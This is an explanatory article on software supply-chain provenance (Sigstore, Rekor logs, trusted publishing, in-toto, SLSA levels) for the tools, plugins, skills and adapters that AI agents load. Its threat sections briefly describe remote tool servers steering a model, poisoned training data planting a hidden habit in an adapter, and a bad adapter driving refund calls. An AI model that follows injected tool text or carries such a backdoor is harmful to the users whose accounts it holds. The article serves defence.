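# Provenance attestation for the tools, plugins and fine-tunes that AI agents load

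## What agents load, and what a record of origin can tell them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, edit a file or send a payment. Developers download many of these tools, along with written instructions and modified model weights, from strangers on public sites, then run them with the developers' own access to files, passwords and accounts. Provenance is a record of where a download came from and what process produced it. An attestation is a signed statement about a download, such as its provenance, in a form that software can check. Software engineers developed both ideas for ordinary packages, and the makers of agent tools have begun to adopt them.

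Engineers call such a file or set of files an artifact. SLSA, a specification that grades how far a user can trust the record of a software build, defines an artifact as "an immutable blob of data", which includes single files, git commits and whole directories.

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that relies on four components the shop didn't write. The agent runs on an open-weight base model, a trained model whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The shop has installed a refund plugin, which contains written instructions for handling refunds (a skill) and the settings that start a small payment program on the shop's machine. It has connected the agent to a remote customer-database server that another company runs. It also applies an adapter, a small file of extra weights that somebody trained to make the base model better at support replies.

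### Tool servers

The agent connects to the payment program and the customer database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to AI applications. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server.

A local server runs on the user's machine. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the client (the agent software on the user's side) launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The program usually comes as a package from a public registry such as npm or PyPI. It is downloaded at installation, and again at later starts if the startup command specifies the newest release. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker who controls a local server can run any command with the client's privileges. In the shop, those privileges cover the payment credentials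 and every customer file on the machine. An attacker can do the same harm without changing the package by putting a malicious startup command in the client's configuration. The protocol therefore requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command in full and wait for approval.

The shop cannot inspect a remote server's program, because the operator keeps the code and the client only sends web requests to an address and reads the replies. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), any request can go to any of the operator's machines, so two calls a second apart may run on different copies of the program. The server cannot read the shop's disk, but it receives every query the agent sends it and any access tokens the shop has granted it.

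Both kinds of server also supply text that the model reads. The client asks each server for a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and combines the lists into one registry for the model. That registry can change while the agent is working. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, a server can notify the client that its tools have changed, and the client then typically fetches the list again.

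### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes three loading steps. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. When a task seems to need the skill, the agent loads the whole instruction file (the recommended limit is 5,000 tokens). Finally, it loads scripts and reference documents only if the task requires them. Someone who reviews only SKILL.md therefore hasn't seen everything the agent may load.

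A skill's instructions become part of what the model acts on, and its scripts run with whatever access the agent has. An experimental field in the skill's file lists tools that the skill may use without further approval, though support for it varies between agents. People share skills as plain folders, through git repositories or inside plugins.

A plugin is an installable package that bundles such parts. Several companies had their own formats until August 2026, when representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a shared one, Agent Plugins 1.0. Its package is a directory with a short manifest, a folder of skills and a file named mcp.json. Each entry in mcp.json gives either a program to launch or the web address of a remote server. In the shop's refund plugin, the entry specifies a command that downloads the payment server from npm, so the plugin folder holds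 the whole skill but only a reference to the server. Even a server that ships inside the folder may later install more packages into a data directory that the client must preserve across updates. The format forbids clients to load package files from outside the plugin's folder, but this rule does not restrict the server process once it is running.

Some clients add components that the shared format does not cover. Plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include hooks, which are shell commands that the client runs automatically at set moments. The SessionStart hook runs at the start of every session, before the user has typed anything. Benjamin Kapner of Red Hat writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) that installing a plugin gives it full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, with no sandbox around any component.

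Users find plugins through marketplaces, which are catalogues, usually in git repositories, that list plugins and where to fetch them. Anyone can set one up, as Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* shows. At installation, Claude Code normally copies the plugin's directory to a local cache. By default, Anthropic turns automatic updates on for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. With updates on, the shop could approve a plugin on Monday and run different files on Tuesday without anyone there changing anything.

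The shared format does not settle whom to trust. Kirschner (2026), writing for the format's steering committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, says that each client remains responsible for publisher identity, provenance and signatures.

### Weights and adapters

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further, and its publisher often distributes it as a full set of weights, many gigabytes in size. An adapter, such as the shop's, is much smaller because it stores only a correction to the base model. The most common design is called LoRA. Both usually come as folders of weight files and configuration files on hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload. The operator downloads them when setting up the model or when its server starts, and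 some servers can swap adapters while running.

A file that holds only numbers can't access the system itself, though some older weight formats can also carry code that runs when the file is loaded. But the adapter helps compute every word the shop's agent produces, including its tool calls. Because the shop has given the agent a tool that issues refunds, a bad adapter can make the agent issue them.

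Users learn about such a file mostly from its model card, a page where the publisher describes the training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a card is a disclosure and not a credential, because nothing cryptographic ties the description to the weights that somebody is running.

### Where an attacker can step in

SLSA marks nine points of attack on the way from a software producer to a user. Agents need a slightly different list, since they also load weights and talk to live servers. For the shop it looks like this:

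| Point of attack | What could happen there |
| --- | --- |
| Source | An author, or an intruder in the author's repository, writes harmful code or instructions into the payment server or the skill. |
| Build | An intruder alters the service that turns source code into a package, so that the package no longer matches the source. |
| Publishing account | A thief with the author's password or access token uploads a release of their own. |
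| Registry | The download site or a mirror serves a substituted file, or a lookalike package waits there under a similar name. |
| Install | The client runs a doctored startup command, or fetches a newer release than the one the shop reviewed. |
| Run time | The remote database server returns new tool descriptions, or replies that steer the model. |
| Training data | Somebody plants examples that teach the adapter a hidden habit. |

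Each package that the payment server depends on has its own path with the same weak points. A skill, by contrast, may have no build, because the agent reads exactly what the author typed. Source review therefore matters more, and some common shortcuts become dangerous. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of a project that requires two people to review every change except changes to documentation, defined as files ending in .md. An attacker gets around the rule by disguising a program as help.md. An attacker changing a skill would not need a disguise, because the file that directs the agent already ends in .md.

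### Digests, signatures and attestations

The simplest defence is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but with a line break added at the end of the file, it begins 5891b5b5. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest, so two files with matching digests can be treated as identical.

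A digest doesn't identify a file's publisher. To sign a file, the publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key endorsed exactly those bytes. For example, the author of the payment server signs release 1.4.2, and the shop's installer checks the signature before unpacking the file. This check is only as reliable as the shop's evidence that the public key belongs to the author. One form of evidence is a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as "releases@refund-tools.example".

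Skills, plugins and models consist of many files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could remove one or mix files from different releases. The publisher can prevent this by signing a list of the files' digests. For the shop's adapter, the list might have two lines, one with the name and digest of the weights file and the other with those of the configuration file, and a single signature would cover both. The check then fails if a file is changed or missing. It also fails if there is an extra file, provided the checking program rejects anything not on the list.

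An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was made. For example, it can state that the package with a given digest was built from commit 7be1 of the refund-tools repository by a particular build service. The signature proves who made the statement. How far to trust the statement depends on whether the signer was in a position to know the facts and had any reason to lie, so a record from an independent build service is more trustworthy than one the package's author typed by hand.

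### Four questions about any artifact

Before loading something, the shop might want to know whether its bytes are the ones somebody approved, who published them, what process made them, and what they will do.

Digests completely settle the first question, for both weights and code. The shop records the digest of the release it reviewed (engineers call this record a pin), and the client refuses anything else, so the download site doesn't have to be trustworthy. A version number gives weaker protection because the publisher chooses it. But digests only work when there are bytes to compare. The shop can record the tool descriptions it receives from the remote database server, but not the program behind them.

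Signatures and certificates can link an artifact to the key or account that published it, but they cannot show who was using that key or account, so a thief with the author's account may pass the check. The organization loading the artifact also has to know which publisher's name to expect, because a lookalike package can carry a valid signature in its own maker's name.

Attestations describe how something was made, and they too are useful only when checked against an expectation. If someone builds the payment server from an altered copy of the repository, a trustworthy build service will still sign an accurate record that names the altered copy. The shop catches the substitution only if it compares that name with the repository it expected. If the two match, a review of the source code also counts for the package, because the record connects them. A similar record for the adapter could name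 the base model, the training data and the settings, but an adapter has no readable source to review. Even someone who knows exactly how it was trained cannot work out from that what the finished weights will do, and repeating the training to check the record is hard.

Provenance cannot establish what an artifact will do, even in principle. SLSA's threat analysis states that its controls cannot directly stop a producer who decides to harm users, and it leaves the decision to trust a producer as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer". Otsuka and colleagues argue that in AI systems the same weights can give different outputs on the same input, so verifying what an agent is does not guarantee what it will do. They are right, but randomness is the smaller part of the difficulty. Even if the shop switched off random sampling, it could not tell from the adapter's numbers how the agent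 will treat a new customer. A programmer can at least read the payment server's source. The skill falls between the two, because anyone can read its text but its effect depends on the model that follows it.

Provenance can still link an adapter to evidence about its behaviour. If a laboratory that the shop trusts has tested the adapter and published the results with the adapter's digest, a matching digest shows that the shop is running the same adapter. The results apply only to that adapter on the base model used in the test, so the shop has to test again if it changes the base model.

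## Signing with an identity and logging the signature in public

The shop can check a signature on the payment server only if it knows which public key belongs to the author. In older signing systems such as OpenPGP, each author creates a pair of keys, guards the private key for years and has to get the public key to every user through a trustworthy channel. Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias write in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) that this makes such systems hard to use and open to compromise.

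A thief who copies the private key can sign new releases until the author notices and persuades every user to stop trusting the key. Legitimate key changes also cause trouble, because a user who sees an unfamiliar key can't tell whether it came from the author or an attacker. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, compared the signing records of five package registries and tested a rule that raises an alert when a package has a new signing key. Of 30 such alerts on packages from Apache projects, 29 were for keys that the project itself lists in a public file, but a user would have had to find that file each time to learn that nothing was wrong. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, concedes that distributing PGP keys has been a continuing problem, but adds that competing systems have given up on solving it.

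Sigstore, a free signing service that the Linux Foundation supports, avoids long-lived keys. Its software makes a new key pair for each release and discards the private key straight after use. Instead of a key, the shop has to know the signer's identity, such as an e-mail address or a particular repository's build workflow.

### Signing one release

Suppose the author keeps the payment server's source on GitHub, in a repository named example-dev/refund-tools. The repository contains a workflow, release.yml, which is a file of build commands. When the author tags a commit as version 1.4.2, GitHub's machines run the workflow, and signing goes as follows:

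1. The workflow run asks GitHub for an identity token, a short-lived credential that GitHub signs. The token lists facts about the run, including the repository, the workflow file and the tag. GitHub is the identity provider here. A person who signs by hand could log in through Google instead.
2. The signing program creates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate soon expires.
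3. The program uses the private key to sign the package's digest, or an attestation that contains the digest, and then deletes the key.
4. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. This is a public, append-only list whose operator cannot alter past entries without leaving evidence. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
5. The program puts the signature, the certificate and the log's proof into one small file, the bundle, which the author publishes with the package.

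When the shop installs the package, its client computes the digest of the downloaded file and checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. It also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that the log's proof is valid.

The certificate has usually expired by the time a client verifies the signature, so the client checks whether it was valid at the time of signing. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) states the condition as t_start ≤ t_log ≤ t_end, where t_log is the time of the log entry, and t_start and t_end are the start and end of the certificate's validity. A thief who recovered the private key a week later could not use it, because any new log entry would be dated after t_end.

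Finally, the client checks that the identity in the certificate, and the provider that vouched for it, are the ones the shop expects. Sigstore issues certificates to anyone who can log in, so an attacker can get a valid one for their own account.

The checks must also all concern the same signing event. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes a bug in Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool. Cosign would accept a bundle that an attacker had crafted with a genuine log entry for some other file, even if the signature on the attacker's own file was never logged. Cosign's developers fixed the bug in versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4.

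### Choosing the identity to expect

For a build workflow, the identity in the certificate has three parts: the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag from which the run started. The payment server's would read

`example-dev/refund-tools/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v1.4.2`

with GitHub's domain in front. If the shop insists on this exact text, the next release will fail the check because its tag will be v1.4.3. Santos-Grueiro looked at 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, and found that a rule demanding an unchanged identity would have raised an alert on 75.8% of them. With the branch or tag left out, the share fell to 13.9%.

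But the branch can be the only sign of an attack. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), a preliminary account of an attack on Red Hat's npm packages, reports that the malicious releases had valid signatures but came from a throwaway branch of the real repository. Sigstore's public log recorded the branch name, but nothing checked it.

Santos-Grueiro proposes holding the repository and workflow file fixed and accepting any tag, but still comparing branch names for projects that sign from maintenance branches. In a sample of 295 packages, accepting any tag but comparing branches cut alerts from 690 to 232. This rule would probably have flagged a release signed from a throwaway branch. It would not stop an intruder who can also create tags, so projects have to restrict who may create them.

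No version of the signing identity includes the site that distributed the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if an author uploads a package to two registries, it has the same signature on both.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

The shop can't download the whole log to look for one entry, so Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. This is a structure in which a single digest, the root, depends on every entry. Write H(x) for the SHA-256 digest of x, and H(a, b) for the digest of a and b joined together. (Real logs put one marker byte before entries and another before pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.)

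With eight entries, the log first computes one digest per entry, h1 to h8, and then combines neighbours until one digest remains:

```
h12 = H(h1, h2)    h34 = H(h3, h4)    h56 = H(h5, h6)    h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)                   h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)
```

The log signs the root together with the number of entries. Suppose the payment server's signature is entry 6. To prove that it is in the log, Rekor supplies three digests: h5, h78 and h1234. These are the siblings of the digests on the path from entry 6 to the root. The client already has the entry, so it can compute:

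```
h6    = H(entry 6)
h56   = H(h5, h6)
h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the signed root, entry 6 is in the tree. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the tree, an attacker would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log of n entries contains about log2(n) digests. With 2^30 entries, about a billion, the proof has 30 digests of 32 bytes each. That is 960 bytes, small enough to include in the bundle.

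### Detecting a log that rewrites its past

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the tree with a particular root. A dishonest operator could later delete the entry and sign a new root for the altered tree. Consistency proofs expose this by showing that a newer tree contains everything in an older one, in the same order.

Suppose somebody saved the signed root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries and supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The checker combines the first two to get the old root, then computes H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) to get the new one. If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had altered entry 3, h1234 would be different, and no choice of digests would produce both roots. The size of these proofs also grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

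The operator can also cheat by keeping two trees, one with a malicious entry to show the shop and one without it to show the author. This is called a split view. The operator only appends to each tree, so each passes every consistency check, and the fraud can be detected only by comparing the roots shown to the shop and the author.

Witnesses are independent parties who make that comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it saw, requests a consistency proof whenever the log publishes a new root, and signs the new root if the proof holds. If the shop's client requires signatures from several witnesses, the operator would need their help to maintain two trees.

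A client can also require entries in several logs, but this helps only if it counts them correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) records that sigstore-go, a verification library, counted entries instead of log operators, so one compromised log could satisfy a rule that required two. Version 1.2.0 fixed this.

Witnesses check that everyone sees the same list, but they don't check whether its entries are legitimate. Programs called monitors read new entries and look for unexpected ones. If a monitor run by the payment server's author finds a signature from release.yml made when nobody was releasing anything, the author learns that someone else is using the workflow.

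### What a log detects, and who is watching

Someone who checks a transparency log can detect a wrongful signature afterwards, but the log does not prevent the signature, the upload or the installation. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that being in the log does not make an entry trustworthy, since an attacker with a compromised identity also gets an entry.

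Detection may come too late for those who install new releases immediately. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which thieves used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Clients that waited a full day before installing anything new would have avoided 36 of the 41, so a waiting period complements detection well.

A larger gap is that none of the 41 releases in these cases carried a Sigstore signature. Some of the attacks predate Sigstore, but in the later ones too, the attackers uploaded files with a stolen token or account. Rekor had no entry for these releases, so a monitor would have raised no alarm. Logging helps against such attacks only if the client or registry refuses unsigned releases of packages that are normally signed. The package manager pnpm has a similar optional setting.

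The most widely documented monitor for Sigstore is rekor-monitor, a free program that checks the log's consistency and searches it for chosen identities. Trail of Bits, a security firm, was still preparing it for production use in December 2025. *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, the funding request for this work, estimated that it would take 320 hours, or two months for one engineer. A maintainer can run the monitor as a scheduled GitHub workflow, and Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes how to receive alerts through a GitHub issue or by e-mail.

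The Go programming language's tools check each downloaded module against a public log of digests. Go users already have a more convenient way to monitor their log, because a website called GopherWatch notifies subscribers when a new version of a module appears there. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Sigstore (2026) said a similar website for Rekor was under construction.

Neither organization says how many maintainers run a monitor. Designs built on transparency logs tend to take monitoring for granted. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads*, for example, assumes that enough outside auditors exist and leaves their work out of its scope. That is a large assumption for a log whose main monitoring tool was still unfinished recently, and the Red Hat case shows what happens when that assumption is wrong.

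### The state of Sigstore's log

Sigstore has run a public log, Rekor, since early 2021, at first with no promise that the data would last. It now runs two versions, of which version 1 is the default. Version 2 stores its tree in static files, which makes it cheaper to run, and adds new entries in batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for a proof. Version 2 also no longer supplies timestamps, so signers have to get them from a separate service. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that witnessing would "soon" become part of the new version.

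In early 2026 Sigstore still planned to make version 2 the default within months, but it has since dropped that plan and will keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future". Projects can opt in to version 2, as NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* documents for a project called AICR. Making version 2 the default would break some client programs, and so will the coming move to signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. Sigstore hopes to avoid disrupting users twice. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that the second change is hard to avoid because Sigstore's original developers built a single signature method into its infrastructure, and quantum computers may eventually break that method.

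Because of the delay, the payment server author's ordinary signatures still go to the existing log. Sigstore had presented built-in witnessing as a future advantage of that log's replacement.

### Trusted publishing

Authors also need permission to upload. For years they stored a long-lived npm token, in effect a password, in their build service, and anyone who stole it could publish. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with the same kind of identity token that Sigstore uses. npm introduced it in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, the registries for Python, Ruby and Rust, also offer it. *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (Braden, 2026) proposed it for Swift's package manager in November 2026.

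The payment server's author opens the package's settings on npm and enters the owner, repository and filename of the workflow that may publish. When the workflow runs, it sends npm an identity token from GitHub. npm checks GitHub's signature on the token, compares the token with the settings and returns a credential that lets the run publish. The credential expires within minutes, so there is no permanent secret for a thief to copy. Because npm makes the check at upload, it also protects users who never verify a signature.

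Setting up trusted publishing doesn't disable the older ways of publishing by default. According to npm's documentation, older tokens keep working until the maintainer disallows them in the package's settings. Even then, a maintainer can still upload by hand with a second factor. In March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published two malicious releases. Axios had used trusted publishing for earlier releases, but the attackers were able to publish without it.

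An intruder can also misuse the authorized workflow itself, as in the TanStack compromise, where malicious packages carried valid build records. The Red Hat attackers were able to use a copy of the workflow file on a throwaway branch because npm's settings name the file but not the branch.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, advised maintainers of critical packages not to rely on npm's trusted publishing yet. It recommended publishing from the maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor authentication, partly because trusted publishing could not enforce a second factor. npm now offers staged publishing, which addresses much of this objection. The workflow uploads a release, but users cannot install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. This helps only if the maintainer restricts the workflow to staging and reviews each release before approving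 it.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

On October 13, 2026, news outlets reported a flaw that let strangers publish other people's npm packages without stealing anything. Researchers at Bloom Security had found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name, even though a name on GitHub can pass to a new owner.

GitHub gives each repository and each owner a number that stays the same when the name changes. It includes both numbers in its identity tokens, but npm ignored them. Suppose the payment server's author sets up trusted publishing for example-dev/refund-tools and then renames the account to refund-tools-ltd. An attacker can register the abandoned name example-dev, create a repository called refund-tools and add a file called release.yml. GitHub issues an accurate token for the attacker's workflow run, and because the names match, npm lets the attacker publish.

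*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package and repositories. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. GitHub permanently retires the names of some heavily used repositories, and Bloom says its count excludes those. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

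A release published this way also carries a valid build attestation. Because the attacker's repository has the old name, the attestation would pass a check that compares only names. The shop would be safe only if its client compared the permanent numbers, or if the shop had pinned the digest of a release it had already reviewed.

Bloom reported the problem on June 6. GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until October 2. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless somebody successfully publishes through it. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker who takes over a name can therefore exploit an unused configuration for at most two days, whereas previously there was no time limit.

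Accounts differ on the flaw's scope. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that it affected only repositories that had never published a version of the package, because npm already used the permanent number after the first release. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement leaves it unclear whether older configurations received the same protection. Maintainers who have renamed or moved a repository can avoid this uncertainty by deleting the old configuration and creating a new one.

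AI agents make such a flaw more serious because they install many packages without a person looking at each one. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) cites Bloom's estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting the packages' own dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this risk, but it also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. If the shop's startup command fetches the newest payment server from npm, the shop would run the attacker's release the next time the agent started.

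### Central services, identity providers and public names

Critics object that Sigstore makes everyone depend on one certificate authority and one log. Josefsson agrees that the log is central but doesn't consider this a major problem, because monitors and witnesses keep the operator honest. The argument is sound for a log that people watch, but Sigstore has only part of that monitoring and witnessing in place.

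Outages are a separate worry. Sigstore aims to keep its log available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, authors cannot sign in the usual way. The shop can still verify existing releases because the bundle contains the log's proof, which clients can check offline. A company that wants more control can run its own copy of Rekor. Another system, OpenPubkey, also ties single-use keys to identity providers but needs less central infrastructure. According to *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024), Docker Hub uses it to sign official images.

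Reliance on identity providers is harder to avoid. Okafor and colleagues point out that a compromised provider can issue a token for an author who never logged in, and Sigstore will grant a valid certificate for that token. For the payment server, GitHub hosts the source, runs the build, issues the token and owns the registry. Okafor and colleagues propose a system, DiVerify, that requires evidence from several independent providers and a report from an isolated component that the signing program is unmodified. Signing takes under 400 milliseconds in their prototype. Accounts with different providers are not independent if they share a recovery e-mail address. Extra providers are also less useful for an automated build than for a person signing by hand, because only GitHub can confirm which workflow it ran.

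Finally, a public log is bad for privacy, because an author who signs by hand with an e-mail address leaves that address in the log permanently. Signing through a workflow instead exposes a repository name, which is usually public already. *Speranza* (Merrill, 2023) presents a way to hide personal identities. The certificate contains a cryptographic commitment that conceals the signer's name, and the package registry publishes a different commitment to the name of each authorized signer. The author then proves that the two commitments contain the same name without revealing it. Merrill's evaluation found the method practical for the largest registries. However, outsiders could no longer search the log for a person's name, so a registry that adopted the method would need another way for authors to discover signatures that someone else made in their name.

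## How in-toto and SLSA record a build, and how valid records came to cover malware

The Sigstore certificate on the payment server identifies the workflow that signed the release. The shop still needs a record of how that workflow turned source code into a package, in a form that software can compare with what the shop expected. The in-toto project defines how to write and sign such records. SLSA specifies what a build record must contain and grades the services that produce it.

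### Layouts and links

Santiago Torres-Arias and four colleagues presented in-toto at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. In their design, every step in making a piece of software leaves signed evidence, so a user can check that the expected people and machines carried out the expected steps.

The project's owner starts by writing a layout. This is a signed plan that lists the permitted steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules about the files that go in and come out. A layout for the payment server might contain these steps:

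| Step | Who may sign | Files going in | Files coming out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch | The author | None | The source files |
| test | The build service | The source files exactly as "fetch" left them | The same files, unchanged |
| package | The build service | The source files exactly as "test" left them | One package file |

Whoever carries out a step runs its command through an in-toto tool. The tool computes the digest of every file before and after the command runs, then signs both lists of digests together with the command. This signed record is called a link.

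The author publishes the layout and the three links with the package. The shop's client checks that the owner signed the layout, that the layout hasn't expired, and that each link is signed with a permitted key. It then compares digests from one step to the next. If an intruder edits refund.js after the tests pass but before packaging begins, the "package" link will have a different digest for refund.js from the "test" link, and the client will reject the release even though every signature is valid.

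The layout can't include the digest of the finished package, because nobody knows it before the build. If malicious code runs inside the packaging step, the build service will sign a link for the resulting package, and the client will accept it. A layout can reduce this risk by requiring two parties to perform the step and get identical files, but that only works if the build is repeatable.

### A common form for signed statements

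With a layout, the owner has to keep the plan up to date and every user has to get the owner's key. Often a user only wants one signed fact about one file. According to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), the later in-toto Attestation Framework fixed the form of a signed statement like this as one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate.

The subject is the artifact, identified by its digest, and the predicate is the claim about it. The predicate type is a label that software uses to determine which fields the predicate should contain, since a build record has different fields from a code review or a vulnerability scan.

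The signer puts the statement in an envelope format called DSSE and signs a string with these parts:

```
"DSSEv1", length of type label, type label, length of statement, statement
```

The signature covers the type label, so an attacker can't pass off a statement as another kind of document. It also covers the statement's exact bytes, so programs that format the same data differently don't have to agree on a standard layout before checking the signature.

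SLSA recommends in-toto statements for its own build records. A shortened record for the payment server might look like this, with the web addresses that serve as type names replaced by plain words:

```
type: in-toto Statement, version 1
subject:
  name: refund-server 1.4.2
  digest: 9c41...e07b
predicateType: SLSA Provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType: GitHub Actions workflow
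    externalParameters:
      repository: example-dev/refund-tools
      workflow: .github/workflows/release.yml
      ref: refs/tags/v1.4.2
    resolvedDependencies:
      example-dev/refund-tools, commit 7be1...
  runDetails:
    builder: GitHub-hosted runner
```

External parameters are the inputs someone outside the build platform can choose, such as the repository and the tag. Resolved dependencies are the artifacts the build fetched. SLSA requires only a best effort to list them all, so a record may include the source commit but omit the dozens of npm packages the build downloaded.

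### Checking a record against expectations

SLSA's *Build*, a guide for verifiers, recommends checking the signature, the identity of the builder, and the build type and external parameters. For the payment server, the shop's client could proceed as follows:

1. It computes the digest of the downloaded package and looks for it among the record's subjects. If the digest isn't there, the record is about some other file.
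2. It verifies the signature on the envelope and looks up the builder in the shop's list of trusted builders. GitHub's hosted machines are on the list and the author's laptop is not.
3. It compares the repository and workflow with the ones the shop expects. A package from an altered copy of the repository fails here.
4. It checks that the ref is a version tag and that there are no parameters it doesn't recognize.

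The last check matters because parameters can change what a build does. If release.yml let anyone who started it by hand set a skip-tests option, that option would appear among the external parameters, and a strict client would reject the release.

A registry can run the same checks when an author uploads a package, or a client can run them at download. SLSA generally relies on people to examine a few build platforms closely and on software to verify the many packages those platforms produce. This saves a great deal of work, but a weakness in one popular platform undermines the records of everyone who builds on it.

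The record above has no field for a SLSA level, which became important in May 2026. Each verifier gets the level from its own list of builders, so two verifiers can assign different levels to the same valid record if one has misjudged the builder.

### What each Build level stops

SLSA 1.2, released in November 2025, has four Build levels, 0 to 3. Level 0 has no guarantees, and each later level adds to the requirements of the one below.

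| Level | What the build platform must do | What this stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build 1 | Generate a record of who built the package, how, and from what main inputs. The record may be unsigned. | Honest mistakes, such as releasing from a commit that is missing from the public repository |
| Build 2 | Run the build on a hosted service, which signs the record. | Changes to the package after the build |
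| Build 3 | Isolate builds from one another, and keep the signing secret away from the build's own steps. | Tampering during the build by insiders, thieves with stolen credentials or other users of the platform |

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 depends on two parts of the build platform, the control plane and the build environment. The control plane, which belongs to the platform's operator, reads the request, sets up a fresh environment and, from Level 2 upwards, produces the record. The build environment runs the author's commands, along with every tool and package those commands download. At Level 3, code in the build environment must not be able to reach the signing secret or leave anything behind for a later build. Level 2 doesn't require this isolation, and the specification concedes that the deliberate attack needed to defeat it "may be easy to perform".

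The levels apply to a single build, so the payment server could reach Build 3 while one of its dependencies has no record. SLSA leaves dependencies out of the levels because including them would force everyone to wait for the earliest packages in the chain to improve. As a result, if a build downloads a malicious dependency in the ordinary way, a Build 3 platform will package it and sign an accurate record of the build.

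An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level with fixed dependencies, complete lists of inputs and repeatable builds. In *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, Smith (2025), who helps run build systems at the software company SAS, would like a future level to restore all three.

### Records of how the source changed

A perfect build of malicious source code produces a malicious package. One of SLSA's examples is the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap, where a contractor with access to the repository committed a change that redirected money to themself. A build containing that change could still have met every Build level, so SLSA version 1.2 adds a separate Source Track with four levels.

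At Source 1, the project keeps its code in a version control system such as git. Source 2 adds a protected history and signed evidence of how each revision came about. At Source 3, the hosting system continuously enforces the project's rules on named branches and tags. Source 4 requires two trusted people to review every change, which would have given reviewers a chance to stop the SushiSwap contractor. SLSA's *Source* specifies that a project's claims start when it adopts a level. They don't cover older revisions, so harmful code already in the repository stays there with no review on record.

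SLSA's Source Track is more useful than its Build Track for the shop's refund skill, which may have no build. Evidence that two people approved the latest change to SKILL.md would help the shop decide whether to load the skill, if they read the prose as carefully as they would read code.

### Letting someone else do the checking

The payment server may have 200 dependencies, each with its own records and its own expected repository, and few shops will check them all. SLSA addresses this with the verification summary, a signed statement in which a trusted verifier reports which artifact it checked, which policy it applied, and what level the artifact reached. The shop's client then needs to check only the summary's signature and result.

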